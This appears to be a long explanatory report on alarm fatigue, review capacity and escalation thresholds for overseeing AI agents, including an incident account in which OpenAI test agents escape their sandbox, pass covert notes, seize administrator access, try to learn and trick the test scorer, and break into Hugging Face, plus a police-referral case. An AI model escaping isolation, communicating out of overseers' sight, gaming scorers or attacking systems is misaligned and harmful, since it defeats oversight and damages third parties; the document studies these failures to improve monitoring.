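The calculation also assumes that Turan's labels are correct, although reasonable people may disagree about which actions are risky. To estimate how much they disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

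Simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk are bound to disagree about it, so real colleagues might agree more than the simulated ones did. If they don't, some of the alerts a company counts as false alarms will reflect differences of opinion between reviewers.

The cost table assumes that a reviewer who receives a dangerous action always stops it. Turan then dropped that assumption. In the new model, the reviewer has a capacity C, and the chance of recognizing a dangerous action falls once the number of actions received, ℓ, exceeds it:

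r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls to 50% at the 50th action and stays at 20% from the 65th on.

Dangerous actions can get through if the monitor lets them pass or if it sends them to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Turan tried every threshold and counted how many of the 83 actions not labeled safe got through.

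| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 dangerous actions get through at the best setting and about 47 when the monitor escalates everything. The extra alarms use up attention the reviewer needed for the dangerous actions.

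This effect depends on the order in which the reviewer sees actions. If the most suspicious come first, additional alarms go to the end of the queue and can't tire the reviewer before they check the earlier ones. The reviewer still has at least a 20% chance of checking each added action correctly, so escalating more never lets more dangerous actions through. By Turan's formula, if all 83 dangerous actions came first, escalating everything would let about 37% of them through, compared with 42% at the best setting in the table.

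Reviewers who read records after the fact can start with the most suspicious ones. A monitor that holds actions for approval can't sort them this way, because the agents are waiting and nobody knows how suspicious later actions will be. A company that reviews actions live therefore has more reason to limit its alarms than one that reviews them afterward.

Turan assumed that reviewers tire and did not test this on people. The simulation's central result, that escalating too much makes the system less safe, follows from the assumed formula. All the results come from one set of 125 actions, two thirds of them dangerous, so a company shouldn't treat 64% as a target for the share of actions to escalate. Where harm is rare, the best share would be far smaller.

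### How security analysts deal with false alarms

Security analysts have reviewed alarms from automated tools for years. In 2013 attackers installed software on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection tool, which raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security center in Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

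*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the Target case and explains that most security centers avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. An automatic response to a false alarm can interrupt a business, so the centers keep people in charge. Like Target, they then rely on those people to notice the real alarm among the false ones.

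Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21, from seven centers. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. In the interviews, however, analysts attributed most of these alarms to benign triggers, such as an old program that the organization knowingly keeps in use. Analysts need to know the organization to resolve such alarms, so better detection of attacks would not eliminate them. The samples are small, and managers helped choose the participants, who may have been more careful than others about criticizing their employers.

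Some centers also judge analysts by how many alarms they close, which penalizes careful checking. An analyst who spends an hour on a difficult alarm looks less productive than one who dismisses ten.

Analysts' accuracy is harder to establish. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 security staff on real alarms and found that 83% of their true-or-false decisions were correct, but that they rarely gave a correct justification. A high score can mean little when most alarms are false. If nine in ten are false, an analyst who dismisses every alarm is right 90% of the time but catches no attacks. Justifications also matter because whoever handles an escalated alarm next relies on them.

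### How well people judge what agents do

Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect. Real reviewers make many mistakes even when they are fresh, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction that the user had set at the start. Often the request looked harmless by itself, and the problem was visible only from earlier steps. An agent might ask to send a file to an approved person, for instance, when the file contained data that the user had said not to share. Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

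| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect spelled out | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

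Reviewers who saw fuller evidence made better decisions than those who saw a short description, but took about twice as long. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

Whether thorough checks are worth the extra time depends on how well the ranking puts harmful actions first. In the earlier example, a team might check 1,200 actions quickly, 60 of them harmful, or 600 thoroughly, 50 of them harmful. At the rates in the table, quick checks would stop 27 harmful actions and wrongly block about 95 harmless ones. Thorough checks with the last display would stop 38 and wrongly block about 78. Thorough checks do better on both counts because the ranking puts 50 of the 60 harmful actions in the first 600. Quick checks would stop more harmful actions only if the second 600 contained more than about two thirds as many as the first 600.

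These rates may not hold in real work. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and reviewers who see only one harmful action in a thousand would probably block a smaller share of both harmful and safe actions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether fewer alarms help. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. Another saw only the ten actions a language model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 60% of the seven and the second blocked 54%. Removing nearly half of the prompts therefore did not make people better at blocking the actions that went too far.

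The session was too short to show much about fatigue, since participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions. Not every approval was a lapse. Among people asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind, and 35% let it read private messages. Yan counted both actions as overreach because nobody had asked for them.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is weaker. The result still suggests that giving people control over which alarms they receive won't necessarily make them check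 those alarms more strictly.

### Whether attention fades with practice

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests did not catch in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

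Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to ask for help when they need it. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

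Attention seemed to rise briefly after a visible failure. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one with failing tests, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When a single correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants caught about as many silent defects before seeing a visible failure as after. If the pattern holds, a true alarm makes reviewers briefly more careful, but a run of harmless cases soon undoes the effect.

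In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. 400 people made these reviews as part of their normal work over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments on the code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

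Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers had stopped looking closely. Better code would explain the fall equally well, because it leaves less to comment on, and the companies behind the agents did update them that year. A count of defects in the approved code would show which explanation is right, but the study doesn't include one. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This suggests a growing backlog, which would give reviewers a reason to hurry even if they were not bored.

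In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, software practitioners described tiring of review, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review altogether when they were short of time. A tool that stops asking about an action after a user has approved it several times may therefore be treating approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust.

Some users stop reviewing entirely and can lose data as a result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how risky automatic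 approval is.

### What reviewers need besides fewer alarms

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete long tasks. In 31% of them, an agent or a checking tool detected a problem, but no response removed the error. In 72%, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the task failed, and usually no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful tasks, where an alarm may well have led to a repair, so the figures overstate how often alarms are useless. They do show that a monitor can detect a problem and still change nothing if its warning goes to another agent that ignores it.

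Companies can watch for signs that reviewers are losing attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as the agents' work becomes more complex. Short reviews don't always mean inattention, though. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the effect of an action spelled out decided faster than those who had to work through a log, and made slightly fewer mistakes.

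Both that paper and Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks so that nobody reviews agents for too long. Yu and colleagues also suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. They did not test either measure, and a drawback of rotation is that reviewers new to a project know less about what is normal there.

Another option is to tell reviewers what they missed. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the gain, because every participant received the feedback. A company can give such feedback only about errors it knows of, so it would have to plant errors or trace later failures back to the person who approved the code.

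## Warnings at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For months before, employees and security software had raised alarms about OpenAI's tests, and most of them reached someone who could have acted.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the agents got onto the internet on July 8. From July 11 to 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI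 never meant to release did most of this.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In its own report, OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made answers.

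### What people and software noticed

The earliest known warning came months before the attack, when two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes the messages, which its reporters had seen. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

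In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service they downloaded software from. By May 26, some of them had also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had not allowed it. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or anyone it told, and it does not describe any action that followed.

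On June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff who investigate security alerts traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and nobody discovered this for another nine days.

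Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. After an alert the next day, responders found the administrator access, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. They also told Artifactory's developer about the flaw the agents had used. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they soon had a new message board.

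OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets, took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and made this public a day later.

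### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, says they "should have". The shorter account mentions that a team saw something in May. It omits the alert of June 27 and doesn't say that response staff identified the message board that month and let the run continue.

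Both August accounts fit poorly with what OpenAI had said three weeks earlier at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported, based on that talk, that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July and cut them off. According to the August accounts, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. The two versions could both be true if some responders saw the messages and their leaders did not.

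Journalists also described the May sighting more bluntly than OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but the people running the July response apparently did not. If so, OpenAI's problem in May was poor communication, which would be easier to excuse than if senior staff had known and chosen to carry on.

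No outside investigator has settled the question. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the agent records that METR reviewed came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. METR could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR wrote that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

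METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to study later incidents. They wrote that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their findings. Almost everything known about the internal warnings comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke anonymously to The New York Times.

### How each warning failed

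| Date | Source of the warning | Response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Two employees, by email | Executives kept to the schedule | Heard and overruled |
| Late May | A team that saw the agents' activity | None that OpenAI describes | Probably not passed on |
| June 27 | Security software | Staff found the cause and let the run continue | Probably not recognized as serious |
| July 5 | Security software, after the outage | Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests | Recognized as a security flaw, but not as a problem with the agents |
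| July 8–13 | None | None | No effective monitor in place |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked about its own data | Not recognized as involving OpenAI's agents |

OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped between July 8 and 13. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI used them on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on these tests. Some safeguards have to be off during a test of hacking ability because they would block the behavior the test is meant to measure. A monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning would not affect the score, so the test did not require OpenAI to leave it off. The two employees had described this kind of gap.

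The June 27 decision is harder to classify because OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue. Responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. If the staff thought the activity was harmless, they failed to recognize a serious alarm, but if they were worried and didn't want to interrupt the test, they recognized the alarm and overruled it.

It seems more likely that the staff misjudged the warning, because the scan had an innocent explanation in ExploitGym. They would have had reason to suspect an intruder if an unknown program had scanned the network, but a scan by an agent in a hacking test looks like part of the test. The staff may have dismissed it as another false alarm, but its source should have worried them more, because the agents were supposed to attack a practice target inside a sandbox, and they were communicating with one another and probing the company's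 own network.

The response on July 5 was quick and, by the usual standards of computer security, competent. Responders treated the agents like an ordinary intruder and closed the way in. But OpenAI then restarted the tests with agents that still had unsolvable tasks and the same habits. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board.

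The missed sighting in May may have mattered most, because the research model was still in training. OpenAI later found that severe cases of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply during one of the model's training runs. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased, and the training process sometimes rewarded them. Someone who acted on the May sighting could have corrected the training before the behavior became established. By July, responders could only contain a model that had already learned it.

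### Which failures cheaper reporting would have fixed

Software raised the alarms of June 27, July 5 and July 19 with almost no effort, so making them easier to raise would have changed nothing. The two employees had already accepted the risk of writing to top executives. But others may have shared their worry and kept quiet, and executives might have found ten emails harder to dismiss than two. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company has internal channels for such concerns and takes every report seriously, according to Yang Liang's Chinese summary of the Times article for DoNews (2026).

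Raising a concern through an official channel can still put an employee's career at risk. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people OpenAI fired around the start of October say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees can see that three people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders lost their jobs. Legal protection could reduce that risk, but it would not have changed the executives' answer.

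Easier reporting would have helped most in late May. A team that sees something odd in a training run may not know whether to tell the security staff, the researchers who own the run or the people who study model behavior, and a busy team may not bother to find out. OpenAI has since acknowledged that behavior like this did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents. A single place to send such reports would have removed that obstacle. Still, the report might well have gone to the same on-call staff who let a run continue in June despite worse signs.

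The executives cited the release schedule in their reply to the two employees, so their stated concern was the disruption that acting would cause. The same concern may have influenced the on-call staff on June 27, but stopping the run would not have been ruinous. Artifactory's failure a week later interrupted OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for two or three days, and the company absorbed the delay.

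The rule for checking alarms also gives a threshold for stopping a run. Suppose an incident would be 100 times as bad as stopping the run to investigate, and the investigation has an even chance of finding the problem. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of serious trouble exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. Responders who knew what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 could hardly have put the chance below 2%.

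Part of the loss fell on Hugging Face, which had to repair its systems and replace its credentials, although it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. If OpenAI counted only a tenth of the total loss, its threshold for stopping would be 20%. On-call staff may use an even higher threshold, since colleagues will notice a needless stop the same day, while a decision to continue usually does no visible harm.

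A pause on June 27 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI had recognized that the agents themselves were the problem, and then retrained them, removed the impossible tasks or watched the tests much more closely. The interruption in July lasted long enough to rebuild a service, but the agents found another way out about a day after the tests resumed.

### How much hindsight flatters the warnings

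Reporters and investigators looked for warnings after the attack, so they found those that came true. Employees of a large AI company probably send executives many worried emails, and nobody has counted the ones that warned of problems that never happened. OpenAI's report also doesn't include the number of other alerts its responders traced to harmless tests during the same months.

Those missing numbers could change the verdict on June 27. Suppose responders traced ten alerts a week to hacking tests. They would have handled 70 in the seven weeks before the attack, and stopping testing for half a day each time would have taken up 35 of those 49 days. At that rate, a rule requiring a stop after every such alert would have been unworkable, and staff would soon have found ways around it.

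The May sighting might also have looked more ordinary then than it does now. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a common problem in training, and most of the cheating it found involved agents looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A team that saw an agent reach the internet without permission could reasonably have assumed it was another case of such cheating.

Even so, these warnings concerned existing problems that people could recognize without foreseeing an attack on another company. The two employees said monitoring was lacking, which executives could have checked within a day by asking which monitors were running on which tests. In May and June, staff saw agents doing things that the sandbox was supposed to prevent, which showed that the isolation had failed. A rule that required a stop only when agents broke out of their isolation would also have caused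 far fewer interruptions than a rule that covered every suspicious scan, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to say how many fewer.

OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have detected the relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so the monitoring would probably do worse on new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitors. An earlier alert would not necessarily have led staff to stop the agents sooner, since the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach and the breach still happened.

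### What OpenAI changed

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's monitors now page staff at any hour. The most important change is that the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a pause should begin within about an hour. On July 19, a pause one hour after the alert would have begun at 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets.

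The rule also makes stopping a run less risky for the person on call, who can point to the deadline if the alert turns out to be false. OpenAI is adding clearer instructions about who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. It is also building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds to the page. These measures reduce the burden of acting, which was the larger obstacle in this case.

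The deadline may lead responders who face many severe alerts to declare them false just to avoid a pause, especially if the team's review budget is too small for a proper check in half an hour. On June 27, staff correctly identified the activity but still judged that the run could go on, and they could have reached the same conclusion within 30 minutes. To prevent this, OpenAI plans to list behaviors that require escalation whatever the responder thinks, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents.

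OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training runs and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack. Its new procedure also covers misbehavior that employees notice themselves, so a team that saw something like the May message board should now know where to report it. The company has not explained what happened after the original sighting, and wrote in August that it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signs.

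OpenAI has accepted far longer delays since the attack than the executives were willing to consider before it. It shut down the research model, paused some of its most advanced training and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. By the end of September it had also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1. Pausing for a few days in June would have delayed its work far less, though nobody at the time could have known how much delay that would save.

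Ignored warnings can also create a legal risk. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that if anyone sued OpenAI over harm done by its agents, the Times headline would be "Exhibit One". Because an ignored email may later appear in court, companies have a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to discourage employees from putting them in writing, which would make true alarms harder to raise.

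## OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, before and after Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police about a ChatGPT user. The alarm was about a user's conduct rather than a model's, but it took the route that a warning about a model might take, from software to staff to management. The next step would have been an outside authority. The user later carried out a mass shooting, and OpenAI's decision is unusually well documented because ministers, journalists and lawyers took up the case.

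### How the alarm stopped short of the police

Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 17, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to judge whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

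About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police, according to The Wall Street Journal. Other outlets' summaries of that report disagree about who decided not to alert them. Fortune (2026) says the employees themselves did, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says management did. Futurism (2026) adds that employees had urged the company's leaders to warn the police. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that leaders including the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team.

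The threshold was the problem if the staff who read the conversations thought they didn't meet it. But if staff thought the conversations met it and leaders overruled them, a lower threshold might have changed nothing, because leaders could have overruled staff again.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400 people. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Reports of nine dead include her. Another 27 people were injured, two of them by gunshots. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gave an early figure of about 25.

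Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for catching returning banned users had missed the account.

### What the old threshold was for

OpenAI has worded its old threshold for calling the police in more than one way. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes it as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An OpenAI statement quoted in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, uses "credible or imminent". With "or", a believable plan without a date would have been enough for a referral. O'Leary's letter uses "and", and reviewers probably applied the test that way.

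OpenAI justified its high threshold in a statement carried by The Greek Courier (2026), arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns. Van Rootselaar was a minor at the time, so she was one of the young people OpenAI was trying not to distress.

People also write about violence for many harmless reasons. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, gives the examples of a novelist working out a murder plot and a graduate student studying dangerous pathogens. Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports Barez's view that current models can't reliably distinguish hypothetical conversations from those likely to lead to harm.

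When a product has so many users and so few of them are planning attacks, even a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. If the company refers 40 of the 50 to the police, and also refers one in every 100,000 other users by mistake, officers will receive about 5,000 false alarms. They would have to investigate about 126 people to find each one planning an attack. Some of those investigations could do harm, for instance if armed officers arrive at the home of a teenager in distress.

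These are good reasons to require that a threat be credible, but the case for requiring that it be imminent is weaker. Whether an alarm is worth checking depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and a harm eight months away can be just as bad as one tomorrow. Waiting makes sense if the company can keep watching and call the police later. But OpenAI banned the account, so it could no longer see what the user did, except through a second account that it failed to connect to the first.

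The reviewers may have applied the test correctly, because there may have been no imminent plan to find in June 2025. US prosecutors, who charged a Washington State man with conspiracy in October 2026, say Van Rootselaar discussed preparations with him from November 2025 until the day of the attack. If a company bans worrying users before their threats become imminent, it will seldom see the threats that its policy requires it to report.

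### What a referral might have achieved

The police already knew Van Rootselaar because officers had come to the home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. Within the previous two years, they had also seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told The Globe and Mail that police had returned the guns about a month before the shooting.

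A referral in June 2025 would have given the police a new and specific reason for concern, months before they returned the guns if the relative's date is right. They might have kept the guns, or they might have added the referral to an already long file without acting on it. Nobody can establish now which was more likely. A referral's usefulness depends on how the police respond, and OpenAI had no control over that.

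The referral would have taken OpenAI little work. Its main downsides would have been a loss of privacy for the user and perhaps some loss of other users' trust. The police would have had to check it. The people who stood to gain most lived in Tumbler Ridge, and they had no part in the decision.

### How OpenAI changed the test

In a letter dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible". Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time before they treat a threat as serious, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

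In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI still promises to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers now need less evidence to conclude that a risk meets that description. They can dismiss a flagged conversation, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk against structured criteria before deciding whether to call the police.

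O'Leary says OpenAI loosened the test "several months ago", which was probably before the February shooting and so not a response to it. Global News asked the company for the exact date. If the change did come first, OpenAI already had a record of the account and a rule that called for referring it, but applied the rule only to new alarms.

In March 2026, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, Osman (2026) reports. According to Solomon, Altman replied that the reassessments were already under way.

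OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account to the police is hard to test, because anyone who rereads the conversations knows what happened next. A fairer test would remove the names, mix the conversations with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and have reviewers who didn't know the case apply the new criteria to all of them. If the reviewers referred the June 2025 account but also most of the others, the new criteria would catch this shooter only by sending the police many false alarms.

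After the shooting, OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In October it announced milder steps it could take before banning a user or calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). An alert to a parent is less drastic than a police visit, so OpenAI can send one on weaker evidence, but it can't reach parents who haven't linked the accounts.

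Staying silent has become riskier for OpenAI. Victims' families have sued, and Canada's justice minister warned in February that the government would change the rules if the company did not, as The Logic reported. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026) describes the province's request for a law to ensure accountability for AI. This pressure makes OpenAI less likely to withhold a serious warning, but it can also lead a company to report harmless people to protect itself, as banks have done with suspicious transactions.

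### More than 200 referrals, and nothing to compare them with

OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no list of countries and no count of arrests or charges. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. Without outcomes, they also can't tell how many of the people referred were actually dangerous.

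The total burden on the police is probably small so far. OpenAI averages a little over two referrals a day, spread over an unknown number of countries. By comparison, its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports about child safety in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, all sent to one American clearinghouse. A referral about possible violence may take much longer to check, though, since officers have to find the person and judge what they intend. No police force appears to have said publicly how many referrals it gets from AI companies or how much time they take.

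OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

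The referral may well have protected a child, but it can't be one of the 200. OpenAI must have made it before the third quarter began, because 54 days before August 13 is June 20. The other news report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. In any event, we could learn little about the rest from two cases that a company picks itself.

Some referrals would be hard to classify even with complete records. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own a rifle and to have Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he was joking, and police neither charged nor detained him. The report was reasonable given what Anthropic could see, whether or not the man was ever dangerous, but it would look like a mistake if only charges or arrests were counted.

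Civil-liberties lawyers worry more about the monitoring that produces referrals than about the number of referrals. Jenin Younes, an American lawyer quoted in the same Al Jazeera article, thinks that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is probably "a bridge too far", but finds it hard to dismiss the concern that AI could help people commit mass killings. Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather see more transparency from AI companies than more reports to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, criticizes a different proposal, to restrict access to chatbots, because it leaves open what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behavior. A legal rule could reconcile the three positions if it defined when a company must call the police and required it to publish the results, but did not require it to search every conversation.

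### Numbers that would settle the question

The most useful figure is what the looser criteria added. Suppose OpenAI made 50 referrals a quarter under the old criteria and 200 under the new ones, and the police judged some of them to be serious threats:

| | Old criteria | New criteria | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Serious threats | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Share that were serious | 40% | 20% | 13% |

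In this invented example, the police would check seven or eight more people for each additional serious threat they found. Most people would probably accept that ratio for threats to kill. If only one of the 150 extra referrals involved a serious threat, whether to accept it would be less obvious and would depend on how the police treated the other 149 people.

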